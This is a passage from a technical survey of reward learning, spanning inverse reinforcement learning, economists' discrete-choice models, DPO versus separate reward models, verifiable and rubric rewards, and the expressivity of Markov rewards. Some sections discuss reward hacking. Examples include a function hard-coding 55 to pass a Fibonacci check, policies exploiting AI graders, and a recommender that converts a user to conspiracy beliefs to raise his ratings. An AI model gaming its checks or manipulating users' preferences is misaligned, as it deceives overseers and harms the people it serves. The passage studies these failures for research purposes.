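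Statisticians expect this kind of result for a well-behaved problem, but its meaning depends on how error is measured. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weight each error in the reward by how sharply the loss changes around the best fit. If a change in the reward leaves behaviour the same, the loss stays flat and the error gets zero weight. The fast rate therefore applies to the part of the reward that can be learned from the data. The bounds also hold when no reward in the class explains the demonstrator's behaviour, but the estimate then approaches the best available fit instead of the target reward.

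Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, split reward learning into two steps. They first estimate the demonstrator's policy by maximum likelihood, a familiar problem of estimating probabilities. They then use a least-squares rule to choose one of the many reward functions that fit the policy. They still think reward learning differs from estimating probabilities. Errors in the policy carry over to the reward, which appears only indirectly in the equations, and each demonstrated step depends on the one before, whereas the textbook theory assumes independent examples.

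Another method, GLADIUS, published by Kang and co-authors in 2025, solves a technical problem with recorded data. The value of an action depends on the average value of the states it might lead to, but each entry in a log shows only one of them. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The right prediction is 5, but its squared error is 25 every time, and more data will not reduce it. A learner that minimizes this error may therefore settle on the wrong values. GLADIUS trains a second neural network to estimate the average, so it can subtract the part of the error that comes from chance. Rawat and Rust trace this correction to a 2008 paper on ordinary reinforcement learning. They report that the method's error falls in proportion to $1/N$ with $N$ data points, provided the networks can represent the right values and the reward of one action in each state is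 known in advance.

### What economists had already worked out

That last condition comes from economics. In 1987 John Rust published a study of how the maintenance manager of a bus company decided when to replace engines. Replacing an engine is expensive, but a worn engine costs more to run. Rust used records of mileage and replacements to estimate these costs as the manager saw them. The approach, now called dynamic discrete choice, extended Daniel McFadden's models of single decisions to sequences of decisions.

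A perfect planner would always do the same thing at the same mileage, but real managers do not. Rust's model explains this by assuming that the manager sees things that the records leave out, such as a strange noise from the engine. Each action's reward gets a private random term, and the manager picks the action with the highest total. If the private terms follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the choices have the probabilities

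$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}\Big]$$

These are also the equations of the maximum causal entropy model with an entropy weight of 1. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models are equivalent, so no one could use a record of states and actions to tell them apart. If two actions are each worth 5, the logarithm comes to 5.69. An economist would interpret the extra 0.69 as what the manager expects to gain by picking whichever action has the better private term that day, while a machine learning researcher would interpret it as the entropy bonus for choosing between the actions by coin toss.

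The algorithms are similar too. Rust's method starts with a guess at the costs, solves the manager's planning problem, computes how probable the recorded choices would be, and adjusts the guess. Rawat and Rust show that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the adjustment matches feature totals the same way maximum causal entropy IRL does.

Economists mostly use these estimates to predict the effects of policies nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Kenneth Gillingham and co-authors, who estimated what Danish car owners want and then simulated other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon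 dioxide emissions.

One problem for such predictions is that choices do not uniquely determine rewards. With 100 states and 3 actions, there are 300 rewards to find but only 200 independent choice probabilities, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

Economists usually respond with a normalisation, fixing some of the unknowns by assumption. A common one sets the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, often to zero, which supplies the missing 100 numbers. The ratios of the choice probabilities then give the differences between the values of actions in each state. The anchor's known reward gives an equation for the value of the state. Subtracting the discounted future value from an action's value leaves that action's reward. The calculation also needs the discount factor, which economists often assume, and the manager's beliefs about what each action leads to,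 which they usually assume are correct.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because the model can still fit any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can give wrong predictions even when the fit is perfect. A simplified version of the bus problem shows that both statements are true.

Suppose a new engine has a 10% chance of becoming worn each month, and that the manager replaces a worn engine half the time. A replacement is ready the following month, and the discount factor is 0.9. The choice data contain one number, the 50%. There are three rewards to find: one for a month with a new engine, one for keeping a worn engine and one for replacing it. Two of them have to be assumed. Set the reward for keeping a worn engine to zero, and compare two assumptions about the cost of replacement:

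| | Cost assumed to be 0.9 | Cost assumed to be 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward for a month with a new engine | 0.88 | 2.59 |
| Replacement rate that the model reproduces | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted rate if the company receives 1 for each replacement | 57% | 57% |
| Predicted rate if new engines last twice as long | 52% | 65% |

The prediction about the payment is the same under both assumptions, because the payment adds a known amount to one reward and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged. To know that amount, an economist would need a way to convert pounds into the model's units of reward. The prediction about longer-lasting engines depends on the assumption, because extra months with a new engine are worth much more if the reward for each month is 2.59 than if it is 0.88.

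An even simpler reward function would fit the data equally well. Rawat and Rust point out that using the logarithm of each action's observed probability as its reward always reproduces the behaviour exactly. In the bus example, this would give a reward of −0.69 for both actions with a worn engine and 0 for a month with a new one. All states then have the same value, so the model only imitates the observed behaviour and predicts a replacement rate of 50% however long engines last.

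Economists have studied which predictions hold under any choice of normalisation. Rawat and Rust report that Myrto Kalouptsidi and co-authors concluded in 2021 that some important kinds do, while others are sensitive to the assumptions. More information can also settle the question, as an invoice for a new engine would in the bus example. In a study of people who read serialised fiction online, researchers assumed that a reader who stops gets no reward from then on. Watching the same person in two environments also identifies the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two.

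An engineer who trains an AI system on an inferred reward often faces a problem like the one with longer-lasting engines. A robot may be faster than the person who demonstrated the task, or it may work in a different building, so its actions have different consequences. Economics therefore offers an early account of when an inferred reward carries over to new conditions. It offers less on how much harm a machine could do by maximising a slightly wrong estimate, since economists mostly use their estimates to predict what people will do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes economics as an "inference culture", aimed at understanding the world, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", aimed at acting in it.

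Comparisons fit into the same tradition, because the Bradley–Terry model is the simplest form of McFadden's choice model. Rawat used a simulation of a worker looking for a job to test what economic knowledge adds. The worker cares about wages and about amenities such as a short commute, and compares pairs of career paths, each 15 periods long. A model with the correct formula and one unknown weight reached 99.9% of the best possible result after 25 comparisons. A neural network with about 1,200 parameters needed 5,000 comparisons to do as well. A third model, which wrongly treated all jobs as having the same amenities, stayed at 91% however many comparisons it received.

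### When nobody knows how rewards become choices

The interface and the economists' models both require a known rule for how a reward gap turns into a choice. Wang and colleagues assume that the link function is known. Economists assume a distribution for the private terms, which is equivalent. Rawat and Rust say that the Gumbel assumption is restrictive but greatly reduces the computation required.

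Suppose an agent can take one of two actions. The first always leads to outcome B, while the second leads to outcome A 30% of the time and outcome C 70% of the time. People have compared the outcomes so often that we know their preference rates exactly. They prefer A to B 95% of the time, B to C 75%, and A to C 98.3%.

Under the logistic link of the Bradley–Terry model, A is worth 2.94 more than B, and B is worth 1.10 more than C. The total gap of 4.04 predicts that people will prefer A to C 98.3% of the time, exactly as they do. Counting B as zero, the lottery is worth

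$$0.3\times 2.94-0.7\times 1.10=0.11$$

so the agent should take the lottery.

Now suppose instead that each unit of reward adds 25 percentage points to the chance of being preferred, up to 95%, after which the curve rises more slowly. The gaps are then 1.8 and 1. Their total of 2.8 falls on the flatter part of the curve, which can pass through 98.3% at that point. This link fits all three percentages equally well, but the lottery is now worth

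$$0.3\times 1.8-0.7\times 1=-0.16$$

and the agent should choose B. Repeating the same three comparisons with another million people would not help. The two links give opposite advice whenever the lottery's chance of A is between about 27% and 36%.

Wang and colleagues prove this result as their Lemma 2, using different numbers. (The lottery printed in their proof, with a 39% chance of the best outcome, is worse than the middle outcome under both of their links. Swapping its two probabilities produces the reversal that the lemma needs.)

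Their Lemma 3 shows that perfectly reliable choices cause a similar problem. If people always prefer A to B and B to C, their choices reveal the order of the outcomes but not the size of the gaps between them. Those gaps determine whether an even lottery between A and C is better than B. It is better if A is 1 above B and C is 0.5 below B, but worse if A is 0.5 above and C is 1 below. As with demonstrations, only mistakes reveal the size of a gap, which is why the theorem requires a minimum slope. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.197 at a gap of 1 but only 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so allowing for gaps of 5 instead of 1 makes the bound on the number of comparisons almost 900 times larger.

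The von Neumann winner doesn't require a link, but it may not maximise expected reward. In the first example, a draw from the lottery is preferred to B 46% of the time (0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 25%), so B wins. Yet if the logistic link is right, the lottery has the higher expected reward. Wang and colleagues note that the winner is sure to match the reward-maximising policy only when actions have no random consequences.

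A defender of existing theory can reply that all statistics depends on assumptions, and that standard methods were enough to find this problem. Any increasing link ranks A first, so the link does not matter if the agent can simply choose A. It matters when the agent has to weigh a chance of something better against a chance of something worse or, as in RLHF, reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

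Asking people more varied questions might also reveal the link. Suppose researchers find an outcome D such that people prefer A to D exactly as often as they prefer D to B. D's reward must then be halfway between those of A and B, whatever the link. The logistic link predicts that both percentages will be 81%, while the other link predicts 72.5%, so the result would rule out at least one of the two links. The test requires finding such an outcome, and it assumes that the same gap in reward produces the same percentage for every pair of outcomes. People may find some pairs harder to compare than others, even when the gaps are equal.

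Someone who wants a separate theory can accept the theorem and still object that it assumes the hardest part, an exact behavioural model. A small error in a choice probability can produce a much larger error in the inferred gap. On the logistic curve, moving from 50% to 51% raises the gap by 0.04, but moving from 98.3% to 99.3% raises it by 0.9. The theorem gives a guarantee about the trained policy only when the error in the reward is at most $g(\epsilon)$, which is about $\epsilon/H$ in the table example.

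## The case that no reward function needs to be learned

People use the trained policy, not the reward model behind it. If engineers can get a good policy without a reward model, they can leave out a step that often goes wrong. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) justifies direct preference optimization (DPO) on the grounds that a reliable reward model is hard to train and a poor one can badly damage the policy.

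### From comparisons straight to a policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of RLHF. For a prompt $x$, they want the policy $\pi$ whose answers $y$ earn the most reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

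This problem has an exact solution. Multiply the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

The objective, written in terms of $\pi_r$, is $\lambda\log Z(x)$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_r$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$, so no other policy does better.

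Engineers cannot easily use this formula as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But they can solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. For a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the difference is

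$$\Delta=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}$$

and the probability of the recorded choice is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Engineers can now adjust the policy itself until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, using the same cross-entropy loss that they would have used for a reward model.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and $\lambda$ is 0.5:

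| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Probability under the starting model | 20% | 80% |
| Probability under the best policy | 65% | 35% |
| $\lambda$ times the log-ratio of the two probabilities | 0.59 | −0.41 |

Both figures in the last row are 0.41 below the true rewards, but they still differ by 1. They therefore give the same prediction as the true rewards, that people will choose A 73% of the time.

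DPO does not need new answers from the policy during training. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable, and the update is weighted to be larger when the policy favours the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

They compared DPO with RLHF that used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's 26%. The largest models in these experiments had 6 billion parameters.

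### Why the ambiguity might be harmless

Data can fit many reward functions equally well. This worries theorists, but Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does no harm in their setting. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, each group of such functions contains one that equals $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ for some policy $\pi$, and DPO uses that one. DPO can therefore represent any pattern of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can, and nobody has to identify the "real" function in the group.

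The proof covers single answers to prompts that the policy cannot influence. Suppose a chatbot holds long conversations, and engineers reward each reply separately. Adding 10 to the reward for every reply to an angry message would not change which of two replies to the same message the reward function predicts people will choose. But a policy that maximised the total reward over a conversation could increase that total by making users angry. Comparisons of whole conversations would distinguish the original reward function from the altered one.

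DPO also keeps the behavioural model. Its log-ratio equals the reward only if people's choices follow the logistic curve, and the lottery example showed that a different curve can fit the same choices and lead to a different action. Unanimous choices are also a problem. If everyone who compares A with B picks A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios of A and B grows, so the best fit gives B a probability of zero however large the penalty weight is. When a dataset has only one judgement per pair, every pair looks unanimous. A separate reward model has the same problem in principle, but engineers can stop training it early or limit its scores before any policy uses them.

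### Whether a separate reward model helps

A reward model trained on a set of comparisons cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, training a policy directly on the comparisons gives the same policy as training a reward model first and then optimizing the policy against it. The conditions are that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, and that training always finds the best fit.

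In practice they found a large difference. Their experiments used Pythia, a family of small open language models, and the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They trained one policy directly on the comparisons with DPO. For the two-stage method, they trained a separate reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and used the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new pair for DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether they used all the human comparisons or only a fraction. Both methods used the same training algorithm and settings, so a better algorithm could not explain the result.

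This is a cleaner test of the reward model's value than the original comparison with PPO, which also changed the training algorithm. Swamy and colleagues tuned the direct method carefully, and it scored well above earlier published results.

They then tried to explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new pairs barely helped, so the quantity of data was probably not the reason. The reward model still improved the policy when all the comparisons came from summaries by a single model, so variety in the data was not the whole reason either. The explanation that held up best is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple judge from fewer examples, and policy training then only has to search among policies that are best according to some simple judge. Leike and colleagues had based their hopes for reward modelling on a similar assumption.

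If this is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. With summaries of only two words, the reward model added about 1 point. The other case used ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A judge with the human-written summary could copy it out, so judging is no easier than writing. The reward model brought no improvement in this case.

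A policy trained with DPO implies a reward for every answer, namely the scaled log-ratio, so researchers can test how well this reward ranks answers. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied why it often does worse than a separate reward model built from the same language model and trained on the same data with the same loss.

Razin and colleagues doubt that the difficulty of writing explains this. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implied reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the separate model's 98.0%, even though the policy behind it could not produce any correct routes.

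Their own explanation is that the implied reward is more sensitive to wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. The implied reward depends on the probability of each particular word, so training that makes "yes" more probable can make "certainly" less probable in the same place, even though both express agreement.

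In one test, the researchers trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the separate model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implied reward was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. They also ran larger tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

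| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Chat from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
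| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The separate model generalizes much better to new wording, but not to new subjects. After training on chat, it was 10 points worse at judging mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. They also note that their result concerns the ranking of answers. Swamy and colleagues could still be right about why the resulting policies differ.

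A separate reward can be useful even after training has finished. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected answers to the same prompts from a language model before and after RLHF, and trained another network to pick out the later model's answers. This network's scores correlated with the reward from the original training at 0.89 or higher. The researchers then split the scores into features that a person can inspect, and used them to detect answers that exploited flaws in the reward, with a precision above 90%. They concede that other reward functions could explain the same behaviour. They also needed known examples of each kind of exploitation to find the suspicious features, so the method helps less with kinds that nobody has noticed.

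### Reward as a training signal

A different argument would apply even to a perfect reward model. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) disputes the common assumption that an agent trained with reward will pursue reward. The essay deals with methods such as PPO, which use reward to make some actions more likely in similar situations. Turner thinks of reward as a tool that shapes the network rather than a statement of how good each outcome is.

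Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, and these are probably about rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that the button changes its network. But it has never acted for the sake of the button, and it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could turn the robot into one that cares about buttons and no longer puts rubbish in bins.

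One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it above all else. Some theorems guarantee a reward-maximising policy, but only if the agent explores far more than any real one could. Turner says that if the same reasoning applied to people, their learning process would force them to travel across the world to take drugs.

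Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and instead ask what kind of training produces good reasoning inside the agent. If that is right, much of Skalse's agenda rests on a mistaken premise, because measuring the distance between two reward functions is of little use when reward functions do not express goals.

But a wrong reward still shapes the agent wrongly. If the person presses the button whenever the rubbish is out of sight, the robot may learn to push it under the sofa, and the result is the same for the household whether or not the robot wants reward. Turner's argument does change which errors matter most. An error in the reward for something the agent never tries cannot shape the network, but it counts fully in theorems about the best possible policy.

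The essay also left open what happens when training starts from a language model, whose training text already discusses reward. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers the direct pursuit of reward more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still does not expect it to arise spontaneously. *Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes agents that stop training before people use them from agents that keep learning during use. The measure that shaped the first kind no longer affects them, and they act on what they have learned. The second kind also act on what they have learned, but the measure continues to shape them as they do so.

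### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, engineers can write the reward down. *Lecture 5*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost, where someone has to judge clarity and completeness, with a request for the sum of the primes below 20. A program can compare the answer with 77 and give a reward of 1 if they match. It can also run a function that should compute Fibonacci numbers and check that the tenth is 55. This approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs no human comparisons or behavioural model.

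*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how post-training recipes changed. In 2022 and 2023, the standard recipe was to train a model to imitate good answers and then apply RLHF. By 2024, openly published recipes combined imitation, DPO and checkable rewards, while companies that kept their methods private used many rounds of RLHF. In 2025, with DeepSeek's R1, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became the centre of the process. In 2026, developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one.

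Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that models trained heavily on checkable rewards still use large amounts of RLHF, which trains on human preferences. According to *Lecture 5*, training now mixes several kinds of reward, and a clean split between checkable and learned rewards is rare in practice.

Rubrics, the written criteria that AI graders apply to open-ended answers, often contain a learned reward, even though they look like a way to avoid learning one. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes criteria for judging research reports and is rewarded when they rank the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the writer of the criteria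 and the grader on pairs of answers with a recorded preference. In these systems, comparisons still determine the reward, though in a form that people can read. Other systems replace human judgement with AI judgement. The grader in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) learns to match the median score that several leading models give for each criterion. So for open-ended work, developers have mostly changed where the judgements come from and how they record them.

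A checkable reward is also only a stand-in for what people want. A function that returns 55 for every input passes the Fibonacci test. More tests would catch it, but no finite set of tests covers every input. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* adds that a correctness check does not determine how much to reward other qualities, such as style, consistency or length. A reward from an AI grader is an even weaker stand-in. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes measuring the problem by having a stronger panel of graders mark the same answers against the same criteria, then counting how often the training grader gives credit that the panel does not. Researchers can then see whether the policy exploits its grader more as training goes on.

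Some evidence suggests that errors in the reward matter less than one might fear. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes training as "robust to erroneous rewards" in its full title, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments in which models improved substantially despite spurious rewards. The effect probably depends on the kind of error. Random grading mistakes do not push the policy in any particular direction, but a grader that always overrates confident answers teaches the policy to sound confident.

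Checkable rewards remove part of the case for a separate theory, but engineers still need to know how far the check can differ from what they want before the trained policy becomes unacceptable.

### What would settle the matter

The most useful experiment on direct training would repeat the controlled comparison on longer tasks. Swamy and colleagues predict that the advantage of a two-stage method will grow when a task needs long-range planning and vanish with unlimited data. If direct training did as well on long tasks with realistic amounts of data, a separate reward model would be hard to justify as a way to get better policies, though it might still help with auditing. Researchers would also need to check whether direct training has its own form of over-optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues left as an open question.

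To find out whether developers still need human comparisons, one could train two copies of a strong model on the same checkable rewards and written criteria, add human comparisons for only one, and ask people to judge both on open-ended work. The models that grade answers against the written criteria would have to be free of training on human preferences, because otherwise both copies would learn from those preferences indirectly.

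Turner's essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Researchers could test for this by offering trained agents that choice in many settings. If agents reliably took the reward, an error anywhere in the reward function could be dangerous, even in situations that never came up in training. If they reliably finished the task, researchers could worry less about those situations and focus on whether the rewards were right for the behaviour the agents tried during training.

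## The case that human goals do not fit in a reward function

Most of the arguments so far assume that a target reward exists, and differ on how to learn it or whether to write it down. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made this assumption explicit in the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received step by step. If the hypothesis is false, a theory of reward learning may be too narrow, even if its theorems are good.

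### Goals that no reward can state

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and has to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. The rewards must be Markov, which means that the reward for a step depends on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. Alice can describe her task in three ways:

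- She can list the acceptable policies, each of which must then earn more than any policy not on the list.
- She can rank policies, leaving some pairs unranked if she likes.
- She can rank trajectories of a fixed length, for example to say that reaching the goal safely within thirty steps is best.

For each kind of description, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. A reversed version of one of their examples shows why. A robot alternates hourly between a hall and a kitchen, regardless of its actions, and sets the lights in each room to warm or cool. The owner wants the two rooms to match but doesn't mind which setting they share. Let $h_w$ be the total discounted reward, over all the robot's visits to the hall, for always choosing warm light there. Define $h_c$, $k_w$ and $k_c$ in the same way for cool light and for the kitchen.

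| Hall | Kitchen | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | Warm | $h_w+k_w$ |
| Cool | Cool | $h_c+k_c$ |
| Warm | Cool | $h_w+k_c$ |
| Cool | Warm | $h_c+k_w$ |

The two matching policies have a combined return of $h_w+h_c+k_w+k_c$, and so do the two mismatched ones. If each matching policy had a higher return than each mismatched one, the matching pair's combined return would be larger. So no Markov reward can express what the owner wants, whatever the discount factor.

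A reward can still get the robot to match the lights. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for each room with warm light, warm light in both is the best policy. But cool light in both then earns less than a mismatch, even though the lights match, so the reward ranks some of the imperfect policies wrongly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that any policy that does not randomise or change over time is optimal under some Markov reward. They think this is too weak a test, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

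Abel and colleagues found an efficient way to check whether a task in a known environment has a Markov reward, and to compute one if it does. They tried it on random lists of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In almost every setting, some lists had no Markov reward, and this was more common when the policies on a list differed more from one another. People do not choose their goals at random, though, so these results are weak evidence about how often real tasks lack a Markov reward.

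Skalse and Abate looked instead at three families of goals that people plausibly have.

The first involves several objectives. Suppose a care robot has ten hours to divide between two residents, and the manager wants to maximise the expected time for whichever resident gets less. The robot should then give each resident five hours. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce a rule for combining objectives only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. With unequal weights, the robot should spend all ten hours with one resident. With equal weights, every division is equally good, so no weights make five hours each the single best choice. Strict priorities fail too, as does maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold, except in trivial cases.

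Caution about risk is also hard to express. Many people would take a sure 5 over a coin toss between 11 and 0, although the toss is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total. The sure 5 is then worth 2.24 and the toss 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward has a total equal to the square root of the original reward's total on every possible trajectory, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. Taking the square root of each step's reward does not work either. Without discounting, one step worth 4 would count as 2, while three steps worth 1 each would count as 3, even though their total is lower.

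The third family, which they call modal tasks, concerns what an agent *could* do, such as the instruction that a robot should always be able to return to its starting point. In a familiar building, a designer can list the places with no way back and penalise the robot for entering them, but the list will be wrong in the next building. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses a genuinely modal task in every environment. Such instructions matter for safety because they leave a margin for error. If a simulator underestimates some danger, a robot that has learned to stay away from risky places will probably cope better than one that has only learned to avoid accidents.

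### When a reward does exist

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for a Markov reward to express it. The paper defines a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are records of everything the agent observed and did, and between lotteries over histories. The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on rational choice in the 1940s.

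| Condition | What it requires | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Values that someone cannot compare |
| Transitivity | No circular preferences | X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X |
| Independence | A preference for A over B survives when both are mixed with the same chance of C | A limit on the average number of accidents |
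| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Strict priority of one value over another |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step | Matching lights |

A Markov reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold, provided that the discount factor may vary from step to step. If only the first four hold, there is still a reward that depends on the whole history. Let $u(h)$ be the value of a history $h$. The reward for a further step $t$ is the amount by which the step changes that value:

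$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

This works for the lights, since the owner can give the robot a reward of 1 whenever its choice matches its previous one. It also works for the square root. If a step raises the total from 4 to 9, the reward for that step is 1, because the square root rises from 2 to 3.

These two goals therefore need only a reward that depends on the history. Reward models for language models already work this way, since they score a whole answer together with its prompt. In other settings this can be difficult, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable in general to learn rewards over histories.

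Memory does not help with goals that violate one of the first four conditions. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many trips as possible, but no more than two complaints a day on average. Careful driving brings 20 trips and 2 complaints a day, while fast driving brings 30 trips and 3 complaints, so the firm chooses careful driving. Now suppose the car is in the garage on half of all days, with no trips or complaints. Fast driving on the other days then averages 15 trips and 1.5 complaints, which is within the limit and beats the 10 trips from careful driving. The firm's preference reverses, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues would say that this is not a goal in their sense, but a critic can answer that many sensible regulations have the same form.

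Modal tasks depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example is requiring a robot to always be able to return to where it started. A history shows where the robot went but not whether it could have come back, so even a reward function that takes the whole history as input needs extra information about the environment.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues from the conditions that anyone who writes down a Markov reward has ruled out goals with incomparable values, and should ask whether that is appropriate.

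Researchers have also studied richer languages for goals. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that rewards with several numbers can pick out any set of deterministic policies. Reward machines instead add a small memory of progress through a task. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a policy ranking that reward machines and temporal logic can express but Markov rewards cannot. It also gives one that Markov rewards can express but temporal logic cannot, so switching from Markov rewards to temporal logic can lose some goals while gaining others.

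All of this is compatible with a theory of reward learning. The first question in Skalse's agenda is which language should express goals, and specialised algorithms already handle some tasks in each of the three difficult families. But most reward-learning methods still fit a single Markov reward, and Skalse and Abate leave open how much regret this causes when the true goal is not a Markov reward. If a Markov reward usually comes close enough, the impossibility results matter little in practice.

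### Preferences that change

A reward function that fits a person's goals today may not fit them next year, because the goals can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If he rates being left alone at 0, a system that plans at least three steps ahead and maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him, because three recommendations total +100.

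The obvious remedy is to choose more carefully which Bob to listen to. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, of which these are four:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob, because the later ratings outweigh the first |
| The person at the start | If Bob starts out as a believer, the system keeps him one, even if he later changes his mind |
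| The person at the end | Even a single step is enough, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than with no system | The system can do nothing at all for Bob |

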